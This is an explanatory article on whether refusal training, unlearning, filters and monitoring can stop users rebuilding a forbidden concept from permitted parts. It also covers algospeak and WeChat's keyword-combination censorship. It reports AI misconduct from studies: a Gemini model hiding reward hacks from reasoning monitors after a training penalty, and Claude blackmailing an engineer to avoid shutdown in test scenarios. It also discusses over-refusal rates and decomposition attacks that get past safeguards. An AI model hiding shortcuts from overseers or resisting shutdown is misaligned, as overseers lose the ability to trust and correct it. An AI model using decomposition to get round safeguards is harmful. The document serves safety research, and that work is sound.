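# Can safety training suppress a concept that users can rebuild from permitted parts?

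## What it means to suppress a concept, and what it means to rebuild one

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Their developers want them to be useful on nearly every subject. The exceptions are chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and other subjects where a good answer could help someone do serious harm. So developers train models to decline certain requests, try to remove certain knowledge from them, and add filters.

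Most of these measures act on one request or one body of text at a time. But a dangerous subject usually draws on many smaller facts and skills, most of which have legitimate uses, and a developer who wants a model that can teach chemistry or repair software has to leave those in place. The question is whether the measures can keep users from reaching the whole subject while its parts stay available.

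### The tiger and the zebra

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes et al., 2024), a short paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates the problem with a toy world of animals described by six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer forbids the concept of a tiger and removes it perfectly, so that the model retains nothing specific to tigers. "Big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them to represent zebras, and "cat" has to stay because people keep cats and ask about them. The model then still has all the parts of the concept, and combining them would rebuild it in one step. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but then the model would also lose the concept of a zebra.

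A concept here is any idea, fact or ability that a developer might forbid. A permitted part is a fact, answer or skill that the developer allows when someone asks for it alone, such as "cat" or "striped". A forbidden concept is compositionally reachable when a person or the model can assemble it from permitted parts, by reasoning or by combining answers.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, defines reachability exactly. The definition starts with a set of parts, C₀, and a list of rules, each of which adds something new once all of its conditions are present. Each round applies every rule whose conditions all lie in the current set, Cᵢ, and adds the results to form Cᵢ₊₁. The process stops when a round adds nothing. The final set is the closure of C₀, and a concept is reachable if it lies in the closure. If the starting parts are ear, eye, tail, big and striped, the first round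 adds "cat", the second adds "tiger", and the third adds nothing.

The word "all" matters in that procedure. Someone who holds only "cat" and "big" can't build "tiger", and neither can someone who holds only "striped". Together they can, even though an inspector who checked each of them separately would have passed both. Spera proves the general version for systems that combine several AI agents. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics is old, and a provisional patent covers the method, but the counterexample is small enough for anyone to check. Spera also found such dependencies in 42.6% of recorded task runs from two public benchmarks for AI systems that use several tools. In Spera's example, a travel assistant needs all of the customer's profile, the flight search and the hotel search to work out the best price.

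Nobody has a complete rule list for a real language model. Shumailov and colleagues concede that it is not always obvious what a given set of harmless knowledge makes possible. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds that abilities are harder to pin down than facts. A fact may be stored in a fairly definite place in a model, whereas an ability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, possibly from different fields. Much of this knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and legitimate uses, so deleting it broadly as a precaution harms the legitimate ones.

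### Three aims behind one word

A developer who wants to suppress a concept may have any of three goals. The first is that the model's answers never contain the concept. The second is that nothing in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would allow it to produce the concept. The third is that users cannot obtain the concept with the model's help by any route. A measure can achieve one of these goals without achieving the others, and much confusion comes from treating success at one as success at all three.

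*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and legal scholars, examines the gaps between blocking a concept in a system's output and removing it from the system. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman leaves the model behind it unchanged. The filter itself also has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole cannot be free of the concept.

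Conversely, removing information from the training data may not stop a model from producing it. A model may still produce a phone number that was deleted from its data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like in general. Similarly, the developers of the image model CommonCanvas trained it without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because some personal photographs in the data happened to show the character.

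Even a model that has not learned the concept and never outputs it may help someone who uses its harmless answers in a way nobody foresaw. Bogen and colleagues rightly call this possibility obvious, but people who claim that a model "cannot help with" a subject often overlook it.

Which aim matters depends on why the developer acts. A person who demands the deletion of personal data may care only about the training data, not about what the model says. If the goal is to prevent serious harm, the final test is whether the user obtains the suppressed content.

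*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that tests of removed knowledge usually look at a model's outputs, while attacks on the same kinds of model show that the parameters still hold the knowledge. Evidence that a model "has forgotten" something therefore often shows only that the model does not say it under ordinary questioning.

### The tools

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The aim is to stop the model from saying forbidden things, but the underlying knowledge can remain in the model.

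Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand inputs that make it fail, including "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, nearly all leading models undergo it. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they tend to lag behind attackers.

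Data filtering removes selected material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Filters make mistakes when applied to internet-scale data, and whether a text is harmful can depend on its context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for suppressing a broad field of knowledge than a narrow behaviour.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Exact unlearning produces a model equal to one that never trained on the material. The straightforward method is to retrain from scratch, but this takes a lot of computation, so most methods for language models adjust the existing parameters to try to approximate that result. Some of these methods barely differ from refusal training. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe one that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions on the unwanted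 subject. Deep unlearning is a stricter standard, which requires that the model can no longer deduce the fact from the facts it keeps. Even exact unlearning does not settle what happens when a user supplies the missing knowledge.

Classifiers are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that read a model's inputs or outputs and block what looks forbidden, without changing what the model knows. An exchange classifier judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it has more information than a classifier that sees only the answer.

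A stateful monitor assesses each request together with the user's earlier ones, and the provider can close an account whose requests are worrying when taken together. Of all these tools, monitoring users comes closest to preventing them from obtaining the concept. But it can also hinder legitimate safety research, and some kinds of misuse are hard to detect even over time.

### Where the parts come together

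Rebuilding a concept requires joining its permitted parts. The user can do this outside the model or in the prompt (the text they give the model), or the model can do it internally.

When a user rebuilds a concept, the model supplies only the parts. A child who gets one answer about cats and another about stripes can draw a tiger without the word "tiger" coming up. Researchers call it decomposition when people deliberately split a forbidden task into requests that are each permitted, then combine the answers.

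The user supplies the missing piece in the prompt. If a model has lost the word "tiger" but still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, a user can explain what a tiger is and then use the concept. Shumailov and colleagues therefore count three sources of a model's knowledge: its parameters, any documents it can look up, and the user's prompt. Bogen and colleagues give a privacy example. A developer removes one person's records and retrains the model. A user then enters that person's age group and address, and the model combines these with patterns learned from similar people to infer the person's state of health.

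When the rebuilding happens inside the model, the model infers the forbidden concept from parts it learned separately, and nobody has to supply them. Barez and colleagues warn that models may rebuild removed abilities this way from the harmless knowledge they retain, but their paper surveys open problems and does not report an experiment.

Where the parts are joined largely determines which tools can work. If the user joins them, changing the model's parameters helps only by making the parts worse, and a safeguard has to examine several requests to detect the attempt. If the missing piece arrives in the prompt, a filter can at least inspect it, but data filtering and unlearning happen too early to remove it. If the model joins the parts, the request may look entirely innocent, and the answer may be the first visible sign.

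### Uplift, false refusal and the WMDP test

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the model than without it, and it is the measure that bears most directly on what users can obtain. For harmful tasks, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as the gain over what conventional tools already allow. They express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, which divides the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. They ask for at least three conditions: people working with search engines and other ordinary resources but no AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. If people achieve nothing without AI and something with it, U is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new ability available.

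In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) instead subtract the success rate of a weak model without safeguards from the rate that an attacker reaches with a strong, safeguarded model. Rises from 10% to 30% and from 60% to 80% are both differences of 20 points, but their ratios are 3 and 1.33. The baselines also differ, since one is a person with a search engine and the other is a weak AI model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that research on human performance uses "uplift" for any improvement through AI, harmful or not. Comparisons of uplift figures from different studies therefore need some care.

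Trials with people are also slow and noisy. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, access to AI made novices 2.2 times as fast at the challenges they completed, and technically trained participants 1.4 times as fast, but the results were not statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed these participants down modestly.

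A false refusal is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. *XSTest* (2023), an early test for it, has 250 safe prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It is now nearly too easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found consistent refusals on only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest items, depending on the model, against 15.2% to 45.2% on a newer and harder set called FalseReject. The paper also separates refusals by whether an input classifier, the model itself or an output filter produced them. On another hard set of harmless prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. On that set, nearly three quarters of what looks like the model's excessive caution therefore comes from a separate program.

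Suppressing a concept's parts along with the whole causes false refusals. If a model refuses every request involving "striped", for example, it will refuse questions about zebras. Cui and colleagues (2025), cited in *Blind Refusal* (2026), found a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and false refusal rates across 32 systems, meaning that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

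The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a multiple-choice test that measures hazardous knowledge indirectly. To avoid publishing dangerous material, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. The version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Researchers who test unlearning want a model's WMDP score to fall towards that level while its score on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, stays the same.

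According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence, though this reservation weakens as models get better at reasoning. WMDP thus tests whether a model knows the parts, but not whether it can combine them. It also doesn't test refusal. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of its questions, which means the models treated nearly all of WMDP as permitted parts.

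## What refusal training and adversarial training change in a model

Models with strong safety training can answer nearly every WMDP question because refusal training works on one exchange at a time, and the developer has marked the parts of the concept as acceptable.

### A loss on a single exchange

The developer first collects requests and decides how the model should respond to each. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method as fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case harmful queries paired with refusals. Developers also include harmless requests with full answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. In the toy world where tigers are forbidden, "Describe a tiger" is paired with a refusal, while "What is a cat?" and "Which animals have stripes?" are paired with ordinary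 answers.

Training then needs a number to lower. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, takes a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give its loss, which for a single pair is

L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability that the model now gives to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of refusing to describe a tiger and halves the probability of describing one, then P is 2, N is 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Training adjusts the parameters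 to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses scores from a second model trained on people's ratings. Each score again applies to one answer to one prompt.

For permitted parts such as "cat" and "striped", the preferred answer is the full one, so training pushes the model towards supplying them. The loss is an average over separate exchanges, and no term in it depends on what two answers reveal together. A model could therefore score perfectly on every example and still give a user everything needed to draw a tiger.

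Refusal training does affect some permitted parts by accident. Xue and colleagues attribute this to "refusal triggers", the wording in the training data that sets off refusals. Harmful requests contain plenty of harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to that too. If most of the forbidden requests mention stripes, the model may start refusing questions about zebras. This is a weak defence against recombination, because it depends on which words happened to occur together in the data, not on which parts the concept needs. Developers also regard it as a fault, and Xue and colleagues propose a way to train it out.

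### The worst case within a set

A model that learned to refuse from a fixed list of requests may fail when someone rewords one. Adversarial training adds a search for such failures. Its standard objective is

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a request, y for the right response, and S(x) for the set of altered versions of x that the developer wants to cover. E is the average over the training examples. Training alternates between an inner step, which searches S(x) for the version on which the model does worst, and an outer step, which changes the parameters to reduce the loss on that version.

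For an image classifier, S(x) might contain every picture that differs from the original by at most a tiny amount in each pixel. Language has no equally natural boundary, so developers assemble the set from rewordings, translations and known jailbreaks. Training on this objective gives no guarantee about inputs outside the set. The model may well generalise to them, but only testing can establish how far. The search may also miss the worst version within the set.

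Adding decomposition to S(x) would create contradictory training examples, because every member of the set has the same target response as the original request. Putting "What is a cat?" into the set around "Describe a tiger" would train the model to refuse a question that other examples train it to answer. No choice of parameters gives a low loss on both kinds of example. The developer has to pick one, and picking refusal means that "cat" is no longer a permitted part.

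Latent adversarial training moves the search inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. If h is the early part of the model and g the rest, the objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

The search is now for the most damaging shift, δ, in the activations, up to a maximum size, ε. Many different wordings may move the activations in similar ways, so one shift can represent jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. The search is also easier because activations, unlike words, vary continuously.

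Protection is still limited, now by the size of the shift, ε, and some shifts may correspond to no text that a user could type. The method also keeps the same labels, so the model should still answer a question about cats. If ε were large enough for a shift to turn the tiger request's activations into those of the cat question, training would again require the model to both refuse and answer the same input.

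### Does the knowledge go, or only its expression?

Neither refusal training nor adversarial training rewards a model for forgetting. A model that knows what a tiger is but refuses to describe it gets the same score as one that refuses because it doesn't know. Experiments are needed to show whether training deletes the knowledge anyway or only controls when the model reveals it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what fine-tuning changes in models small enough to analyze in detail. They trained models to count how often certain letters, chiefly "a", occur in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred once more than "a", so a model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. Models tended to do this when they had seen little counting of "b"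 earlier. Jain and colleagues call the added piece a wrapper. When the fine-tuning had used small adjustments, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting.

The next experiment used models that write short children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists, and fine-tuning then taught them to stop. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had kept most of the ability. This is a strong tendency rather than a law, because larger adjustments during fine-tuning did more damage to old abilities in some of the counting experiments.

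Lee and colleagues used DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text to train GPT-2 medium, an early language model, to avoid abusive language. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its parameters hardly changed, and the components that promote toxic words were essentially unchanged. The paper describes the model's ability to produce toxic text as "not removed, but rather bypassed", because small changes spread across the layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered those components less.

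The DPO loss discourages large departures from the original model, so small changes are partly to be expected. Toxicity is also more a style of speech than a body of knowledge.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) test for knowledge more directly in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They used three small open chat models and questions that such models often refuse, such as the average IQ of a country. They gave each model a neutral sentence that merely named the country, occupation or person, and recorded the activations. They then used a linear probe, a simple regression on those activations, to predict the number the model gives when it fails to refuse. In the largest model, the predictions for occupations correlated with the model's answers at around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Predictions were markedly worse for the two smaller models.

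Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, which had no refusal training. These probes sometimes worked on the chat versions about as well as probes trained on those versions, but they often failed for political figures and invented names. Where they worked, the information had evidently survived refusal training in much the same form. The study doesn't show that the numbers are true, and many of the questions have no reliable answer. The jailbreak may also have led the models to invent some of the numbers, since probes usually predicted the numbers better from activations recorded during the jailbreak.

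Other research suggests what the refusal mechanism consists of. According to *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the activations governs refusal across a range of chat models. The paper also describes work showing that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they refuse it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) uses that distinction in a defence, since a model may still register that a request is harmful while it complies. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal mainly in the middle blocks of the network and in its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning quickly degrades the internal structure behind refusal, and that general forgetting does not fully explain this.

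Most of this evidence comes from small or open models, because outsiders can't inspect the leading ones in the same way. Still, it all suggests that training gates concepts rather than deleting them, as the training objectives would lead one to expect. Even deleting a concept would not stop users from rebuilding it, because its parts would remain. Gating also leaves the finished concept in the model, so anyone who gets past the refusal doesn't need to rebuild it.

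### A penalty that fell on the wording

Training can also change what a model mentions without improving what it does. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the model a good score without doing the task. For example, a model asked for a sorting program might write one that returns the expected output for the test lists without sorting them.

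*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the frequency of hacking words stayed roughly the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the other run.

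This was a small run that was not used in any released model, and it concerns conduct rather than knowledge. It is useful here because Google measured the wording and the behaviour separately, and the behaviour got worse while the wording improved. Measuring only the wording would have shown a large improvement. A test that counts refusals can mislead in the same way if users can get the content in some other form.

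### Teaching reasons

Some safety training generalizes further from its examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of stopping Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 near-copies of the test in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they regenerated the answers so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% when they enlarged that set to about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

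The same improvement came from just 3 million tokens of quite different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated check of its behaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. In one step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

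This is the best evidence against the view that safety training can only cover its own examples. A related study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different intended behaviour, so the fine-tuning examples alone evidently don't determine what a model learns from them.

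A model that had learned why tigers are forbidden might therefore recognise an unfamiliar route to one. But Kutasov and colleagues studied a model's own misconduct, in scenes that gave it all the information it needed to judge the situation. When a user asks only about cats, the model has nothing to apply the principle to. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

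### Judging the content of the answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed what it judges in safety training. The paper starts from a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to sort requests by their apparent intent. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, fully answered one request but refused another that sought exactly the same information in more suspicious words.

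Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. In its first stage, the model learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

Here h is the helpfulness of the answer and s is its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Severe violations of the content policy get a safety score of 0, and milder ones score between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a sound alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal.

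Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete description of a tiger scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general account of big cats that leaves out the tiger might score 0.6 and 1, for the highest reward of the three, 0.6. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to judge answers by whether they would materially lower the barrier to harmful action.

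Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit acts, though the added failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

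GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

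Later researchers have adopted the approach while still using refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that safety centred on refusals can be shallow and brittle, but it keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and tries to make refusals more constructive.

Safe completion can make recombination harder by making the parts less detailed, since ten general answers give a user less to work with than ten precise ones. But the reward still depends on one prompt and one final answer. An accurate answer about cats is safe and helpful, and so is one about stripes, so both earn the full reward even if the same person combines them. Yuan and colleagues did not test combined answers.

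### Could the training cover combinations?

Safety training could suppress a concept that a user rebuilds within a single conversation, because the prompt in these objectives can include everything the user and the model have said so far. A developer could label a question about stripes as acceptable when it stands alone and as forbidden when it follows questions about cats and size. These labels are consistent because the two inputs differ. An adversarial search could look for sequences of questions that the model fails to detect, and a safety score could apply to the whole conversation.

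Training can only sample the possible combinations of permitted parts, because thirty parts can form more than a billion subsets, even before anyone varies the order or the wording. The model would therefore have to generalise from the examples to the underlying idea. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether explanations would help with this generalisation, but their results give some reason to think so. Such training would also cause more false refusals, since a child doing homework on zebras may well ask about size and stripes just after asking about cats.

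More training of this kind no longer helps once the user spreads the questions over separate conversations. Unless the provider gives the model earlier conversations, it receives the same text from someone piecing together the concept of a tiger as from someone curious about cats. Its response depends only on that text, its parameters and chance, so no training can make it answer one and refuse the other.

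## Coded language: how a banned meaning survives the banning of its words

Social media companies faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. For years they have tried to keep certain subjects off their platforms, or at least out of search results, relying heavily on lists of banned words. Users who wanted to keep discussing those subjects changed the words. Researchers call the result coded language, or "algospeak" when people adopt it to avoid automatic moderation.

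A word-based filter blocks any post that contains a word on its list. If "tiger" is on the list, the filter blocks "I saw a tiger" and "Tiger Woods won again" but passes "I saw the big stripy one", because it checks for the word and not the meaning. Anyone whose message would be blocked has a reason to reword it, whether or not the message is harmful.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, apply the distinction between addressees and bystanders from Herbert Clark's theory of conversation to coded language. The addressees are the people a speaker wants to reach, and the moderation system is a bystander. A code works when the addressees share some knowledge with the speaker that the bystander lacks.

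### Renaming and composition

Users can express a banned meaning in permitted words in two quite different ways. One is renaming, which gives the whole meaning a new name. If members of a zoo forum start calling the tiger "Gerald", the word means "tiger" to everyone who knows the nickname. A moderator who learns the nickname can add "Gerald" to the list of banned words, but this also affects posts about people called Gerald.

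Composition combines parts that don't express the banned meaning on their own. If the word "tiger" is banned, someone can write that the animal is a cat, that it is very big and that it has stripes. The moderator has nothing to add to the list of banned words, because each statement is permitted.

One way to distinguish renaming from composition is to replace the parts of a message one at a time with something harmless. In renaming, the banned meaning disappears only when the new name is replaced, whereas in composition replacing any necessary part removes it, even though none of those parts conveys it alone.

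Most research on algospeak is about renaming, where users replace a banned word with a new one. It is good evidence that banning words does not ban their meanings, but weaker evidence about concepts that users can rebuild from permitted parts, since renaming a concept doesn't involve assembling it. A filter that interprets language better can catch a new name, but it doesn't help much against assembly from parts if it never receives the parts together.

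### What happened to Instagram's banned tags

In 2012 Instagram banned some hashtags popular in communities promoting eating disorders from its search results, though people could still post with them. Others stayed searchable, with a warning and links to help. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied the aftermath in 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, and Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises their findings.

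Users largely stopped using the banned tags and instead created hundreds of near-copies of the 17 moderated terms, with an average of about 40 per term and 107 for one of them. Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Posts with the new tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

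A count of banned words would have made the ban look successful, much as Google's count of hacking words did when it penalized its model's written reasoning. It's less clear that the ban made the communities more active. The summary describes no similar community that escaped the ban, and the people who learned the new tags may already have been the most committed. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, does offer a plausible mechanism: before the ban, a search returned only the tag the user typed, but afterward it brought up dozens of uncensored variants.

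The team suggested leaving the tags searchable and sending people who select them to a page of links to help organisations, or having the search box suggest recovery-related terms. Both ideas try to change what users find without restricting the words they use.

The new tags were just new names for the old ones, and a diligent moderator could have listed them. According to Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), some users later began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether, which leaves a word filter with nothing to match.

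### Changing words out of caution

Many people who use algospeak are not trying to say anything forbidden. In 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators found by searching the app for 70 known coded terms. The creators made videos on subjects including sex education, books, comedy and daily life, and had mostly learned by trial and error which words seemed to cause trouble. One, who makes educational videos about sexual assault, said a video was removed for "harassment" because it contained the word. Many had also noticed TikTok detecting established codes, which led them to invent new ones.

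The interviewers chose people who already used coded language and relied on what those people said TikTok had done. The study therefore explains why creators change words, but it can't show how often TikTok removes harmless videos.

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured the habit on a much larger scale, using 200,913 Chinese film recaps from 96 YouTube channels. In these videos, a narrator retells a film with captions. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao extracted the captions with software, had GPT-4o propose words that looked altered, and checked the proposals by hand to build a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

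Nearly 80% of the channels and 15.1% of the videos had at least one altered word. These figures are lower bounds because Zhao counted only Latin letters that replaced Chinese characters, such as "L" for the second character of "elf" in a caption. Creators altered words about killing more than words about any other topic, but still changed only 5.5% of their occurrences. They also altered "first" and "most" thousands of times, apparently because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims, even though film recaps are not advertisements.

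Zhao then restored the captions to plain words and ran a 5% sample through two commercial detectors that creators use to check their text before posting. The sample contained 171 terms that creators had altered, and at least one detector flagged 61 of them, or 35.7%. One detector also raised 947 flags on terms that creators had left alone, and the other raised 3,116.

The detectors received the plain words, so the 35.7% does not measure how well they detect coded language. It shows a mismatch between the words creators fear and the words the detectors flag as risky. Neither detector is Douyin's own filter, and a Douyin vice president has dismissed some of the supposedly sensitive words as rumours. Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than platforms' actual moderation does.

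Creators altered words more selectively in videos with an embedded advertisement. The overall alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in these videos, after adjustment for caption length and the channel's follower count. But the rate for superlatives, which the advertising rules cover, was higher, at 3.0% compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day.

### Meanings that exist only in a combination

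The sentence "Love the way you smell today" is pleasant and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but the sentence becomes an insult when it is written on the photograph. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) use this example in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* to explain a test they built at Facebook. Many of the test's 10,000 memes attack people only through the combination of text and picture.

The test's main device is the benign confounder, a minimal change that makes a hateful meme harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the sentence a compliment again, while keeping the skunk and changing the sentence to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes it a statement of fact. Annotators looked for such replacements for every meme they had judged hateful. In the final test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the text and picture are combined, 10% are hateful in the text or picture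 alone, 40% are confounders and 10% are other harmless memes.

A classifier that receives only the text has to give the skunk and the roses the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Half of the test set is hateful, so guessing scores 50%. In 2020, a text-only model scored 62.8% and the picture-only models about 52%. The best model that used both scored 69.5%, while trained human annotators scored 84.7%. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) describes the entry that came third among 3,173 participants in a competition run by Facebook, and reports that the entry was still clearly less accurate than people.

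Those scores are now out of date. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) confirms on this set and two others that models using both text and picture beat those using only one. It also finds that a picture-only version of CLIP, a model that links images with text, did much better than a text-only version. The picture-only version still had some access to the text, because a meme's words are printed on the picture and CLIP can read them to some extent.

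*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four leading general-purpose models of spring 2026 on the 354 test images of a related dataset, HarMeme. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an accuracy of 78.8%, and Kimi K2.6 was barely better than chance at separating harmful memes from harmless ones. The 78.8% can't be read as a rise from 69.5%, because HarMeme has different images and labels, and the 2020 models had trained on examples from their own test's dataset, whereas these four were used without further training. Newer models may well do better, but the result suggests that judging a combination remained hard for some strong models even when both parts arrived in the same image.

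WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, has approached combinations with a longer kind of list. Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata (2017), in *We (Can't) Chat*, studied it at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Each entry on WeChat's list is a set of one or more components, K = {k₁, …, kₙ}, and the rule is

block message m if every k in K occurs somewhere in m

With one component, this is an ordinary banned word. With several, the filter blocks a message only if it contains all of them, in any position, so each component can stay permitted on its own. The filter uses the same condition as Spera's definition, in which tiger is reachable from cat, big and striped together.

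Ruan and colleagues found the entries by sending the text of news articles through a WeChat group chat and cutting each blocked article down to the fewest words that still triggered the block. Between December 2016 and March 2017, they found 42 combinations about a crackdown on Chinese human rights lawyers. One was the English terms "China", "Arrest", "Human Rights" and "Defenders". The group received the four terms when a user with a Chinese account sent them separately, but when the same user put them in one sentence, the message never arrived and WeChat gave no notice of the block.

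Most of the combinations (88.1%) included the name of someone affected by the crackdown. All but one applied only in group chats, which can have up to 500 members. The sample leans towards political news because that is what the researchers sent, and WeChat may work differently today. But WeChat evidently used this method more than once, since Citizen Lab's *WeChat Censorship* reports that in 2020 the app had blacklisted more than 500 combinations about COVID-19.

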